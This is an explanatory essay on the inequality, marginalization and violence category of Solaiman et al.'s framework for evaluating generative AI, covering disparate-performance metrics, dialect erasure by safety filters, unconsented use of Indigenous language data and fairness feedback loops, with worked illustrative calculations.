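# Inequality, marginalization and violence in Solaiman et al.'s framework for evaluating generative AI

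## What the framework is and what this category asks for

Social impact evaluation is the attempt to measure how generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, affect the people who use them, the people they depict and the societies around both. Developers routinely measure how well these systems write code or answer exam questions, but no official standard exists for which social impacts to measure or how to measure them. In 2023, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, and the machine learning researcher Zeerak Talat, together with a large group of co-authors, published a guide intended as a step towards such a standard. They sort social impacts into twelve categories. One, "Inequality, Marginalization, and Violence", concerns systems that shut groups of people out, deepen disadvantages those groups already have,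 or supply material for abuse.

### Authors, method and versions

Solaiman et al. began with two expert workshops, followed by a session at FAccT 2023, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Thirty researchers then spent a year reviewing the literature. Gohar and Talat (2025), two of the framework's co-authors, summarize it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They say it is intended for researchers, developers, auditors and policymakers. Their definition of social impact covers what a system does to people and to society at large, but they concentrate on effects that are "active, measurable, harmful", which largely leaves out a system's benefits. They also describe the framework as a living document and its categories as non-exhaustive, so Solaiman et al. may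 still have thought a harm important if it is missing from the list.

The framework exists in three versions, which differ enough that it matters which one a claim comes from. The preprint appeared in June 2023 on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or without formal publication. A year later, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2024) expanded the text in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. The library record of this 2024 revision lists 31 authors and 56 pages, and already assigns the work to *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*. The 2025 chapter appeared in that handbook on 18 December 2025. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2025) shortened its title to *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems* and added a 32nd author, Apostol Vassilev, whom they had thanked in the 2024 revision for comments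 on drafts.

arXiv lists its latest version, dated 28 June 2024, as withdrawn by Talat. The withdrawal does not look like a retreat from the framework, since Talat went on to co-write the February 2025 summary and is second author of the 2025 chapter. It does cause a practical nuisance. arXiv keeps all versions of a paper under one number, so a citation to "Solaiman et al. 2023" can point to either text, and some of the most usable material (the list of measures described below, for instance) is missing from the earlier one.

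The 2024 revision also lists who wrote each section. Fourteen people worked on the section about bias and stereotypes, and nine on the one about unequal performance. Dylan Baker, Yacine Jernite, Solaiman and Talat wrote the part on community erasure; Jernite, Solaiman and Talat wrote the part on long-term marginalization; and Solaiman and Talat wrote the part on abusive or violent content. The number of contributors is only a rough guide to effort, but the difference is visible in the 2023 preprint, where the advice on this category is short and mostly qualitative.

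### The two halves, and where this category sits

The framework's first half deals with the base system: a model together with components such as its training data, before anyone has chosen a particular use for it. The authors list seven categories that an evaluator can examine at that stage:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- disparate performance
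- environmental costs and carbon emissions
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- data and content moderation labor

The second half of the framework, on people and society, covers effects that arise only once a system interacts with its users and surroundings. Its five categories are trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labor and creativity; and the wider AI ecosystem and the natural environment.

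*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this division. Measuring a skewed portrayal of some group in a model's training data or outputs is part of evaluating the base system. Evaluating the effect on society means showing that the skew feeds systemic discrimination, which requires evidence about where and how people use the model. Findings about the base system can warn of a harm, but evidence from society is needed to establish that it has happened.

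Solaiman et al. acknowledge that the framework's second half, on people and society, is the weaker one. The 2023 preprint says that most taxonomies of societal impact lack evaluations, or even examples of evaluating society. It adds that evaluation can intrude on people, because measuring how harm is distributed across a population requires highly personal information, and it asks evaluators to examine how they obtain consent and the limits of that consent. The conclusion of the 2024 revision still concedes that the people and society half "has limited case studies". It also recommends giving all categories equal importance, which is hard to reconcile with Gohar and Talat listing what evaluators should prioritize as an open question eight months later.

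Solaiman et al. divide this category into three parts. Community erasure is the loss of a group's language, topics or presence from a system, often as a side effect of measures meant to stop harmful output. Marginalization covers disadvantage that builds up over time, both when developers leave a group out and when they include it without its consent. Abusive or violent content covers threats, harassment and nonconsensual sexual images, including images of children.

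Each part describes the harm, then has a passage headed "What to Evaluate", then one on mitigations and interventions. In the 2023 preprint, the base-system categories discuss the limitations of existing evaluations instead of mitigations. An evaluator who wants to know how far to trust a test for erasure or marginalization will therefore find little in the parts on those harms and has to go back to the base-system category that the test came from.

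The "What to Evaluate" passages of the 2023 preprint are brief. For erasure, the authors advise measuring disparate performance after developers add safety provisions, such as filters, moderation and refusal training, and considering who the human moderators and labelers were. For marginalization, they advise measuring disparate performance again after someone adapts the system to a high-risk task in a field such as health care or the courts, taking the context of that deployment into account. For abusive content, they call for care around trauma, point to research on related harms such as image-based sexual abuse, and say evaluators should settle questions of consent with the person concerned, but they propose no similar measurement.

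The category's use of "violence" is narrower than the word suggests and mainly covers violent or abusive content and its effects on people. The 2024 revision excludes generative systems embedded in robots, vehicles and drones, so a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian is out of scope. Military use and weaponization appear elsewhere in the framework, under concentration of authority. The 2023 preprint also excluded existential risk, the possibility that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. These limits are not a defect in a guide to social impact, but a finding of "no concerns" under this heading has no bearing on physical safety.

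### Disparate performance and how to measure it

Two of the three parts rely on repeating a test for disparate performance, which means that a system works better for some groups of people than for others. This differs from stereotyping, in which a system makes biased associations, as when an image generator draws every doctor as a man. A speech recognizer that makes more errors with Black speakers than with white ones shows disparate performance. Solaiman et al. cite such racial disparities in speech recognition and note that people adapt the way they speak to be understood.

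Much of the cause lies in the data. The 2023 preprint reports that 5% of the world's people speak English at home, while 63.7% of internet communication is in English. A model trained mostly on internet text will have far more training data for some languages, dialects and subjects than for others. Widely spoken and digitized languages also tend to have more evaluations available, so evaluations are likely to be scarcest where models are likely to perform worst.

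The basic procedure is to run the system on comparable tasks in different languages, accents or topics, and to hold every group's results to the criteria used for the best-served group. The evaluator then disaggregates, which means reporting a score for each group in place of one average. The 2023 preprint names no metrics for this. The 2024 revision does, and these three are the simplest:

- **Subgroup accuracy** is the share of correct or acceptable outputs within one group.
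- **Worst-case subgroup performance** is the lowest of the subgroup scores.
- **The min-max ratio** is the lowest subgroup score divided by the highest. A value of 1 means that the two are equal.

Reuel and colleagues restate the category in an appendix and also list precision, recall, calibration and AUC. Precision is the share of flagged items that should have been flagged, and recall is the share of all such items that the system flagged. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. These metrics suit classifiers, but for generated text or images the evaluator must first decide what counts as a good output, and that choice can favor one group before anything is measured.

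An example shows why the average is not enough. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,200 harmless questions, with 1,000 in group A's dialect and 100 each in the dialects of groups B and C. The developer then adds a safety filter and runs the same questions again.

| Share of acceptable answers | Group A | Group B | Group C | All questions | Worst-case subgroup | Min-max ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
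| Before the filter | 92% | 84% | 69% | 89.4% | 69% | 0.75 |
| After the filter | 91.5% | 80% | 55% | 87.5% | 55% | 0.60 |

The overall score falls by about two points, which a developer might well accept for the sake of safety, but Group C's score falls by fourteen. The first row alone would be enough to find disparate performance in the base system, but both rows are needed to see that the filter made it worse. The same comparison works for the part on marginalization if the filter is replaced with an adaptation for a hospital.

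A developer can raise the min-max ratio by making the system worse for group A, so the ratio should always appear with the scores behind it. The worst-case figure is noisy because it usually comes from a small group. With 100 questions, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. If the developer had used new questions for the second run, group C's fourteen-point drop would be only just larger than chance could plausibly explain. Reusing the same questions makes the comparison more precise.

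There are also too many groups to test. Five characteristics with four values each yield 1,024 combinations, and no test set will have enough questions for all of them. Reuel and colleagues describe the exponential growth in subgroups as a critical challenge for this category. Someone has to choose which groups to test, and the evaluation will miss the worst-served group if that group is left out. The 2023 preprint sets no threshold above which a gap counts as a harm, so the evaluator also has to set one and defend it, preferably before seeing the results.

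### Who has taken the framework up

The framework's most visible uptake has come from its own authors and their collaborators. Several of its authors helped organize EvalEval, a workshop on evaluating evaluations, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. A research coalition of the same name has since used the framework to survey what developers and outsiders report about AI models. Seven of the survey's 35 authors, including Solaiman and Talat, also co-wrote the framework. Reuel and colleagues, who wrote the survey, chose the framework because they found other taxonomies too detailed to apply, too general, or limited to model behavior.

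The survey covers only the seven base-system categories. It excludes the people and society categories on the grounds that their impacts depend on deployment and base model developers often lack the necessary knowledge of context. It therefore has no figures on how often anyone evaluates inequality, marginalization or violence as the framework defines them. Its figures on disparate performance are the nearest available substitute.

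The team gathered 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model, and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. Annotators scored each on a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. For a sample of 390 judgments, two people scored independently and gave the same score 85% of the time. The team also interviewed ten representatives of model developers.

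Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap probably overstates the difference in diligence, because the developers' average includes every release that lacked an evaluation, while the third-party papers were found by searching for evaluations and could hardly score zero. The count of omissions is easier to interpret. Of the 186 release reports, 121 (65%) contained no evaluation of disparate performance, and 93 (50%) contained none of sensitive content. One interviewee said companies pay more attention to toxic output because they fear for their reputations, and thought this fear applied less to performance gaps.

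Among developers that reported on disparate performance, most of the highest scores went to groups that build models for many languages, such as the European consortium behind EuroLLM (3.0), BigScience (2.33) and Cohere (2.0). OpenAI averaged 1.18, Anthropic 0.67 and xAI 0. This suggests that much of the reporting compares languages and may include little about dialects, disabilities or other differences among speakers of one language. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully each evaluation was reported and did not judge whether it was sound.

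Assessing either erasure or marginalization requires a score from before the filter or adaptation was applied, and about two releases in three came without one. Unless outside researchers have since published suitable figures, the evaluator will have to produce them, which requires access to the earlier version of the system. Outsiders can sometimes get that access for models with downloadable weights, but rarely for closed ones.

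## Testing whether safety filters erase communities

Safety provisions can help some people and harm others. A filter that removes hateful text helps the people the text attacks, but it also removes some harmless text by mistake, which harms the people who wrote it. The 2023 preprint claims that marginalized groups are harmed more than others by this kind of protection and benefit less from it. Community erasure occurs when the mistakes concentrate on one group's dialect, subjects or reclaimed language, meaning former slurs that members now use among themselves without hostility.

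Some of the evidence comes from social media, where moderation has a longer history. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed users about removed posts and accounts. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people all reported more removals than other users did. Conservatives' removals often involved material that broke the sites' rules, such as misinformation or hate speech. Transgender users often lost posts that platforms had classed as adult content even though the posts followed the guidelines, and Black users often lost posts about racism. These are self-reports, and people may judge their own posts leniently. Even so, the contrast matters for test design, because a high removal rate is not in itself an error. An evaluator has to separate harmless posts from harmful ones before counting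 removals.

### How the four provisions remove speech

The 2024 revision names four common provisions: data sourcing, human moderation of training data, automated moderation of training data, and keyword deny-lists. Most of this happens before anyone uses the model, so it can erase a group from a system without anyone seeing a refusal.

Data sourcing is the choice of where to collect text. A developer who favors news sites and encyclopedias, and avoids forums because they contain more abuse, will also miss many of the places where people write informally in their own dialect. Because the developer never judged individual posts, an evaluator can't calculate an error rate and can only compare a group's share of the data with an outside estimate of what that share should be.

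The results of human moderation depend on who the moderators are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked 641 people to rate how toxic 15 posts were, and ran another study with fewer people and several hundred posts. Some posts contained anti-Black language, and others were in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate the posts in African American English as toxic. A developer who hires many such raters to filter training data will keep more anti-Black posts and remove more ordinary posts in African American English.

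Automated moderation can inherit those judgments, because classifiers learn from human labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on widely used collections of labeled tweets. One classifier flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English closer to white Americans' usage. The true gap was probably wider if the original raters had marked some harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, because the comparison treats their labels as correct. Raters also became less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning that its author was probably writing in African American English, which suggests that some of the bias comes from missing context and is fairly easy to reduce.

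Keyword deny-lists are the crudest of the four because they ignore context. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a large collection of English web pages that Google built to train language models. Google had removed every page containing a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. This filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of pages in white-aligned English. It also removed many pages about sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of the removed pages that mentioned "gay" and found that 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

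The same figures suggest that fixing the deny-list would only partly correct the shortage of African American English. The dialect made up just 0.07% of the pages that remained after filtering, and the removal rates imply that its share beforehand was only about 0.11%. Unless the software that identified dialects missed a lot of text, most of the shortage arose earlier, in data sourcing, and an evaluator who tested only the deny-list would overlook it.

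Lost training data does not prove that the finished model serves a group worse. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested this more directly. The study applied several methods for reducing toxic output to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured how well it predicted different kinds of text before and after. Its predictions worsened more on African American English, and on text that mentioned minority identities, than on white-aligned English. Human ratings of the generated text showed the same pattern. The paper traces the damage to toxicity datasets in which dialect and identity words were spuriously correlated with toxic labels, so the methods suppressed both. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to the before-and-after test that the framework recommends. However, GPT-2 is a very old model, so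 the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems.

### Running the test

Solaiman et al. leave the design of their test for erasure open. One workable version has five steps.

1. Choose the groups with their members. Legal lists of protected classes are a starting point, but they have gaps: the 2023 preprint gives caste as a category worth adding for systems built on South Asian data. Members will also know which words the group has reclaimed and which of its subjects tend to get blocked.
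2. Collect two samples for each group, one of harmless posts by its members or about its concerns, and one of attacks on it. The harmless sample should include hard cases, such as reclaimed slurs and posts that quote abuse in order to condemn it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) offer a ready-made start in *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test cases covering seven groups, though short invented sentences are no substitute for how people actually write.
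3. Ask several people to label each item, including members of the group, and keep every person's label along with whatever background information that person agrees to share.
4. Run both samples with the provision and without it. An output filter can simply be off for one run. Refusal training requires access to the model as it was before that training. For a filter on training data, the full test means training two models, so most evaluators will have to settle for measuring what share of each group's documents the filter deletes.
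5. Compare the groups' error rates, then repeat the calculation using only the labels that group members gave. If the result changes much, the disagreement over what counts as harmful is itself a finding.

Two error rates matter: the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items the filter blocks, and the miss rate, which is the share of harmful items it lets through. Suppose an evaluator tests an output filter on 1,000 harmless posts from each of two groups and on 200 attacks against each group. Without the filter, every post appears. The invented results with the filter are as follows.

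| | Group A | Group B | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts blocked | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 8 points (5.6 to 10.4) |
| Attacks missed | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 15 points (7 to 23) |

For the first row, the standard error of the gap is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or 0.012. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.4 points either way. The formula assumes that the posts are independent. If 50 people wrote all of group A's posts, the real margin would probably be wider, and the evaluator should sample by author instead.

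Either rate can mislead on its own, because a filter that blocks nothing has a false-positive rate of zero for every group, and one that blocks everything never misses an attack. Group A loses three times as many harmless posts as group B (first row), and twice as many of the attacks on it get through (second row). Without the second row, the developer could reply that the filter is strict with group A because A receives more abuse, and that A gets better protection in return.

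Changing how strict the filter is would not fix both errors, because a more lenient filter would let through more attacks on group A and a stricter one would block more of A's harmless posts. The filter is worse at telling attacks from harmless posts for group A, so the developer needs better training examples or better labels. If the filter had missed only 5% of attacks on A, the gap in the first row might reflect a trade-off that some of A's members would accept, and the evaluator would need to ask them.

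Harmless posts usually far outnumber attacks, so error rates from a test sample can understate how many harmless posts a filter blocks in everyday use. If each group had a forum with 10,000 posts, 2% of them attacks, the filter would block 1,176 harmless posts and 140 attacks in group A's forum, so about nine in ten blocked posts would be harmless. In group B's forum, it would block 392 harmless posts and 170 attacks, so about seven in ten would be harmless. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed 2%, which an evaluator should replace with a measured figure where one exists.

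### Whether the gaps persist

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) found much the same problems in five widely used commercial moderation services, based on about five million queries. The services often treated identity words such as "black" as signs of hate speech. They too often blocked counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed implicit hate speech, which uses coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. For LGBTQIA+ people at least, the services made both kinds of error, as with group A in the example above.

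Filters on training data still seem to have side effects too. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models to identify developers' filtering strategies, then ran such strategies themselves. The strategies reduced harmful content but also increased the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

The evidence on refusals is thinner. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 invented biographies of its users and then asked it for censored or illegal information. The model refused more often when the biography described someone young, female or Asian American. Many of those refusals may have been correct, because the requests were for restricted material, so the study is better evidence of unequal treatment than of filters blocking harmless speech. To test for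 erasure, an evaluator would need to repeat the study with harmless requests.

Reward models, which score a language model's candidate answers during training, could also cause it to lose a dialect, even if no posts are blocked. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, compared reward models on paired texts in African American and white mainstream English. The reward models' agreement with human preferences was about 4% lower on the African American English texts, and they tended to favor answers in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English.

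The gaps seem to have outlasted the early classifiers in which researchers first found them, but these studies cannot show how large the gaps are in systems released in 2026. Companies also update moderation services without much notice, so an evaluator should record the version and date of every tool tested.

### Erasure without a performance gap

The 2024 revision says only that its test "can give signal to possible erasure". One reason for caution is that a gap can have causes other than the filter, though comparing results with and without the provision mostly solves this problem. A harder problem is that the test can miss erasure, because a system may answer every group's questions equally well and still leave one group out of its descriptions of the world.

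Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, looked for that kind of absence. They analyzed 150,000 stories of up to 100 words that five language models had written about American students, using prompts that didn't specify the characters' identities. Only 47 stories, or about one in 3,200, discussed Native Americans. That count alone is weak evidence, because such a short story may not mention anyone's ethnicity. The content of the 47 stories is stronger evidence. More than three quarters presented Native Americans as historical objects of study, as in a story about a girl called Amy whose essays "echoed empathy for displaced Native Americans". When a Native American student appeared in a science or economics class, the story usually presented that student's success as extraordinary.

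Vassel and colleagues count both outright absence and this replacement of living people with a stock image as erasure. They cite psychological research linking such portrayals to a weaker sense of belonging among Native American students, but they did not measure how these stories affect readers. They did not compare filtered with unfiltered models either, so the stories could reflect the training data alone. The models are also several generations old.

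The method is easy to borrow, though. An evaluator can ask a system for a few thousand ordinary stories or pictures without specifying anyone's identity, count who appears, and have members of the group read or view a sample. Repeating the test without the safety provision would show whether the provision contributed to any erasure. An evaluator who skips this test can report whether the system blocks a group's speech, but should be wary of reporting no erasure.

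### Remedies and the risk of weaker filters

Solaiman et al. recommend involving marginalized populations in the design of safety provisions, and investing in representative crowdworkers with proper pay and mental health support. The studies of raters give some support to the call for representative raters. But hiring them may achieve little if the developer settles each label by majority vote. If one rater in ten comes from a group, the other nine will still decide whether that group's reclaimed words are offensive. Sending posts in a dialect to raters who speak it would probably work better.

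The drawback of that solution is that members of a group spend their working day reading attacks on themselves. In its section on moderation labor, the 2024 revision suggests that evaluators document whether workers have regular breaks, immediate trauma support and longer-term professional help, and whether the employer limits how much traumatic material they see in a session. It also warns that outsourcing and insecure employment make these conditions hard to verify. An evaluator may have to report that they could not confirm the developer's claims about its workforce.

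The framework also recommends working with groups that have experienced erasure and documenting its patterns. For this recommendation, the 2024 revision mistakenly cites its reference 312, a paper on the cost of training language models. The 2023 preprint cites Shahid and Vashistha (2023), *Decolonizing Content Moderation*, which is clearly the right paper. It is missing from its alphabetical place in the 2024 reference list, so it seems to have been dropped during revision. Shahid and Vashistha interviewed 19 Bangladeshi users whom Facebook had restricted for breaking its community standards, and many of them felt that the platform was imposing Western norms. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common wrongful restrictions are, but an evaluator can use them to choose test cases.

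A more technical remedy is to give users control over the filter. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for reclamation*, built a chatbot that let people adjust the toxicity threshold for its output, so that someone who uses a reclaimed term could let it through. In a pilot with 30 participants, they found signs that people considered this more usable than a fixed threshold. The pilot was small, and usability is a poor measure of erasure. Adjusting the threshold also cannot restore language that a developer removed from the training data.

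The main objection to these changes is that weaker filters may expose the same groups to more abuse. This is serious because these groups are frequent targets, and a mistaken block may do less harm than a threat that gets through. The objection is strongest against loosening a filter for everyone. Better labels can reduce both mistaken blocks and missed abuse, and a personal threshold lets the person who will see the output choose. Personal thresholds are harder to defend when the output is public, since a user who relaxes the filter can post the result where others will read it. Members of a group may also disagree about which error is worse. An evaluator can at least measure both error rates at each available setting and ask members which they prefer.

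## Testing for marginalization that builds up over time

Marginalization usually happens more slowly than filtering, which can remove a group's language from a system in a single training run. A group that already has less access or voice than others gets worse service, or loses control of something that belongs to it, and this leaves it in a weaker position the next time. Solaiman et al. say this can happen through exclusion or through inclusion without consent.

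### Exclusion and unconsented inclusion

Exclusion starts with disparate performance. Solaiman et al. give the example of developers putting more resources into languages that models already handle well, which reinforces the dominance of those languages. People who get poor answers in their first language have a reason to switch to English, which leaves less text in their first language for training the next model. Price can also push them toward English. Providers often charge by the token, a fragment of text, and the 2024 revision points out that text in an unfamiliar language can break into more tokens, so the same request costs more. An evaluator who tests only answer quality would miss this difference in cost.

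Each step in this loop is plausible, but Solaiman et al. do not measure the loop as a whole. For health care, they cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that scored Black patients in the US as less sick than they were. The study is good evidence that software can steer care away from a group that needs it, but the algorithm did not generate text, so the study can't show how often a medical chatbot would do the same.

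Developers can marginalize a group by including its data or language against its wishes. Solaiman et al. observe that some researchers are working to improve AI performance in Indigenous languages while the Indigenous groups themselves resist this use. They give the example of the Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, citing a 2021 *Wired* article, *Māori are trying to save their language from Big Tech*. They add that others continue to profit from historically exploited Indigenous groups.

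This complicates the rest of the framework, because the disputed work would count as progress on a test for disparate performance. Suppose an outside company copies recordings of Māori speakers without permission and uses them to halve its speech recognizer's error rate in their language. The gap with English shrinks, but the speakers have lost control of their recordings. To catch this, an evaluator has to look at the developer's records as well as the system's output. The records should show where the material came from, who agreed to its use and for what purpose, and what the developer did if anyone refused. The evaluator should also find out who earns money from the result.

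For work on Indigenous languages, Solaiman et al. recommend following established principles of Indigenous data sovereignty, the idea that a people should govern data about it. They name the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance and offer the FAIR principles as an alternative. They do not explain how the two sets differ, or what an evaluator should accept as proof that a developer followed either. They also recommend respecting the right to refuse and crediting local researchers.

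Consent is harder to establish for a language than for one person's data, because one speaker cannot consent for everyone who shares the language. An evaluator could ask which body, if any, the community recognizes as able to consent on its behalf, and should record any disagreement about that. If the community refuses, the system will probably continue to perform badly in its language. The evaluator should then report the poor performance together with the refusal, and should not press the developer to improve it.

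### Repeating the test when the use changes

To check for exclusion, an evaluator repeats the test for disparate performance after someone adapts a system to a high-risk task. Solaiman et al. include health care, the courts and election information among such tasks.

One of their examples is a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. They cite a May 2023 *Fortune* article about a plan by the National Eating Disorders Association, a US nonprofit, to use a chatbot called Tessa. Because the article is about a plan, it isn't evidence of how well a chatbot serves people or whether it serves some groups worse. But the example is useful for working out what a repeated test would involve.

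An evaluator of such a chatbot would first list what had changed since the last test. For instance, the developer might have trained the model on counseling conversations or given it new instructions. The evaluator would also need to know which replies the model generates and which ones a person wrote in advance. Prewritten replies can still fail a group, probably because the software picks the wrong reply or the reply assumes a different kind of patient. An evaluator can read all the prewritten replies but has to sample generated ones repeatedly.

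The test questions would then have to change, because a system that answers general questions equally well in two dialects may still fail to recognize that a person is in danger when they describe their symptoms in one of them. People from each group should help write the test conversations, and clinicians should decide beforehand which replies would be dangerous. The evaluator should count dangerous replies separately for each group, because even if 95% of replies are acceptable on average, a few of the rest could encourage someone to eat less.

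One metric in the 2024 revision, the expected effort needed to turn an unfavorable decision into a favorable one, seems particularly useful here. For a chatbot, this could be the number of attempts a person needs to get an acceptable answer. Suppose 90% of people in each group eventually get one, but those in group A need 1.3 attempts on average and those in group B need 2.6. A test where everyone keeps trying would show equal success rates. In practice, many people in distress will give up after the first bad answer, so more people in group B will end up without an acceptable one.

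The evaluator should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the instructions or the provider replaces the underlying model. Closed models can make this difficult, so a hospital or charity that wants repeated tests is better off negotiating access and notice of model updates before it signs a contract.

### How a fairness rule can lower a group's prospects

Even a good test at launch measures only how a system treats people, while marginalization also depends on what happens to them afterwards. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined the difference using a mathematical model of bank lending. In the model, a borrower's credit score rises if the borrower repays a loan and falls after a default. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected change in score is

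gain × *p* + loss × (1 − *p*), where the loss is a negative number.

For example, if repaying a loan gains a borrower 75 points and defaulting loses them 150, a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying can expect to lose 15 points (45 − 60), and one with an 80% chance can expect to gain 30 (60 − 30). Borrowers with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying are worse off on average if they get the loan.

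Banks usually need better odds than borrowers do, because a default can cost the bank the amount it lent while a repaid loan earns only the interest. Suppose a bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Of its 1,000 applicants, 100 are in Group A and 900 are in Group B. In Group A, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. In Group B, 720 have a 90% chance and 180 have a 50% chance. The table compares three policies.

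| Bank's policy | Share of A and B given loans | Average score change, A | Average score change, B | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 20% and 80% | +10.5 | +42 | 370 |
| Lend to both groups at the same rate | 80% and 80% | −3 | +42 | 300 |
| Maximize A's average score | 40% and 80% | +12 | +42 | 360 |

The second policy follows a common fairness rule called demographic parity, and it is the only one that lowers group A's average score. To satisfy the rule, the bank lends to 40 people in A who have only a 50% chance of repaying, because A is so small that losing money on these loans is cheaper than lending less to group B. If A made up a third of all applicants, the bank would instead lend to 40% of each group, which would give A its best result and halve lending to B.

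The first policy also does some harm. It raises group A's average score, but it raises B's four times as much, so the gap between them grows. The third policy follows Liu and colleagues' suggested alternative, which is to improve the disadvantaged group's outcome directly while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In this example it helps A more than the fairness rule does, and costs the bank less. But it requires predicting fairly accurately how a loan affects the people who receive it.

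Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximizing bank never lowers a group's average score in this model, as long as the bank needs better odds of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score. Demographic parity can raise the average, lower it or leave it unchanged, and so can equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Neither rule is always better than the other. The researchers' simulations, based on about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003, agreed with the theory.

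This argument against fairness rules is weaker if the bank underestimates how often members of group A repay. The bank will then refuse people whom a loan would have helped, and Liu and colleagues find that the rules cause harm in fewer cases. Such underestimates seem quite likely when the bank has little data on a group.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) used similar lending dynamics to study when a fairer policy turns out better for everyone. Their lender chooses a policy by weighing its own losses against fairness. More fairness always costs the lender something on past data, but that cost can disappear once loans have changed the borrowers. If the fairness rule protects the worse-off group without refusing more people in any group, the condition for this is that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves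 them less costly to the lender than rejecting them would. If the rule aims at equality and may cut lending to the advantaged group, the lender's gain on one group must also outweigh its loss on the other.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that the lender's losses, when measured by its errors, could shrink because applicants had become less qualified, probably because people with very poor prospects are easy to classify correctly. If an accuracy test is repeated over time, a rising score for a group could therefore mean that the group is doing worse, so the evaluator needs to track people's circumstances separately.

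Some of this reasoning carries over to generative AI. Suppose a hospital's chatbot refuses medical questions more often in one language than in another, and the hospital sets it to answer equally often in both. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, the break-even accuracy is again two thirds. If the chatbot is right only 60% of the time in the language where it used to refuse more, speakers of that language will on average be worse off for getting more answers. Equal refusal rates would look like an improvement in the test for erasure, so the evaluator should check accuracy before recommending them.

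The numbers for loans do not carry over to chatbots. A loan has two outcomes, which a credit score records, but a chatbot's answer can be partly right, and no single score measures its effect on someone's life. Users can also ignore bad advice or check it elsewhere, and some groups have better access to a second opinion than others. Liu and colleagues assume that being refused has no effect on average, and they follow people through only one round of decisions. The first assumption is reasonable for many loans but not for a person who asks a crisis service for help. Liu and colleagues show how to drop it by giving refusal its own expected effect, and an evaluator of a health chatbot should use that version.

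### Feedback through generated training data

A system can also disadvantage a group when later models train on its output. The 2024 revision warns that training on generated text or images can create a self-reinforcing cycle in which some groups become more overrepresented and others more underrepresented. It cites *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024), which found that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. The losses can be hard to notice at first. If a dialect's share of the training data fell by a tenth with each generation of models, the first drop might look like noise, but after five generations the dialect would have 59% of its original share.

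Later work suggests that the usual quality checks would not catch the problem in time. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text, using a dataset of short biographies. Differences between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of model collapse (the general decline that can follow when models learn from generated data) appeared, and even while the models were getting better at predicting text. The effect was strongest when models trained repeatedly on their own output.

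The experiments used one dataset under controlled conditions, so they are weak evidence about how fast the effect would appear in a commercial model trained on both human and generated text. They are still a good reason to compare groups at every retraining. An evaluator should keep a fixed test set of human-written text, because a test set refreshed with generated text could drift along with the model. It would also help to ask the developer what share of each group's training data is synthetic, because filling a shortage of text in a small language with generated text may make the problem worse.

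### Deciding what counts as marginalization

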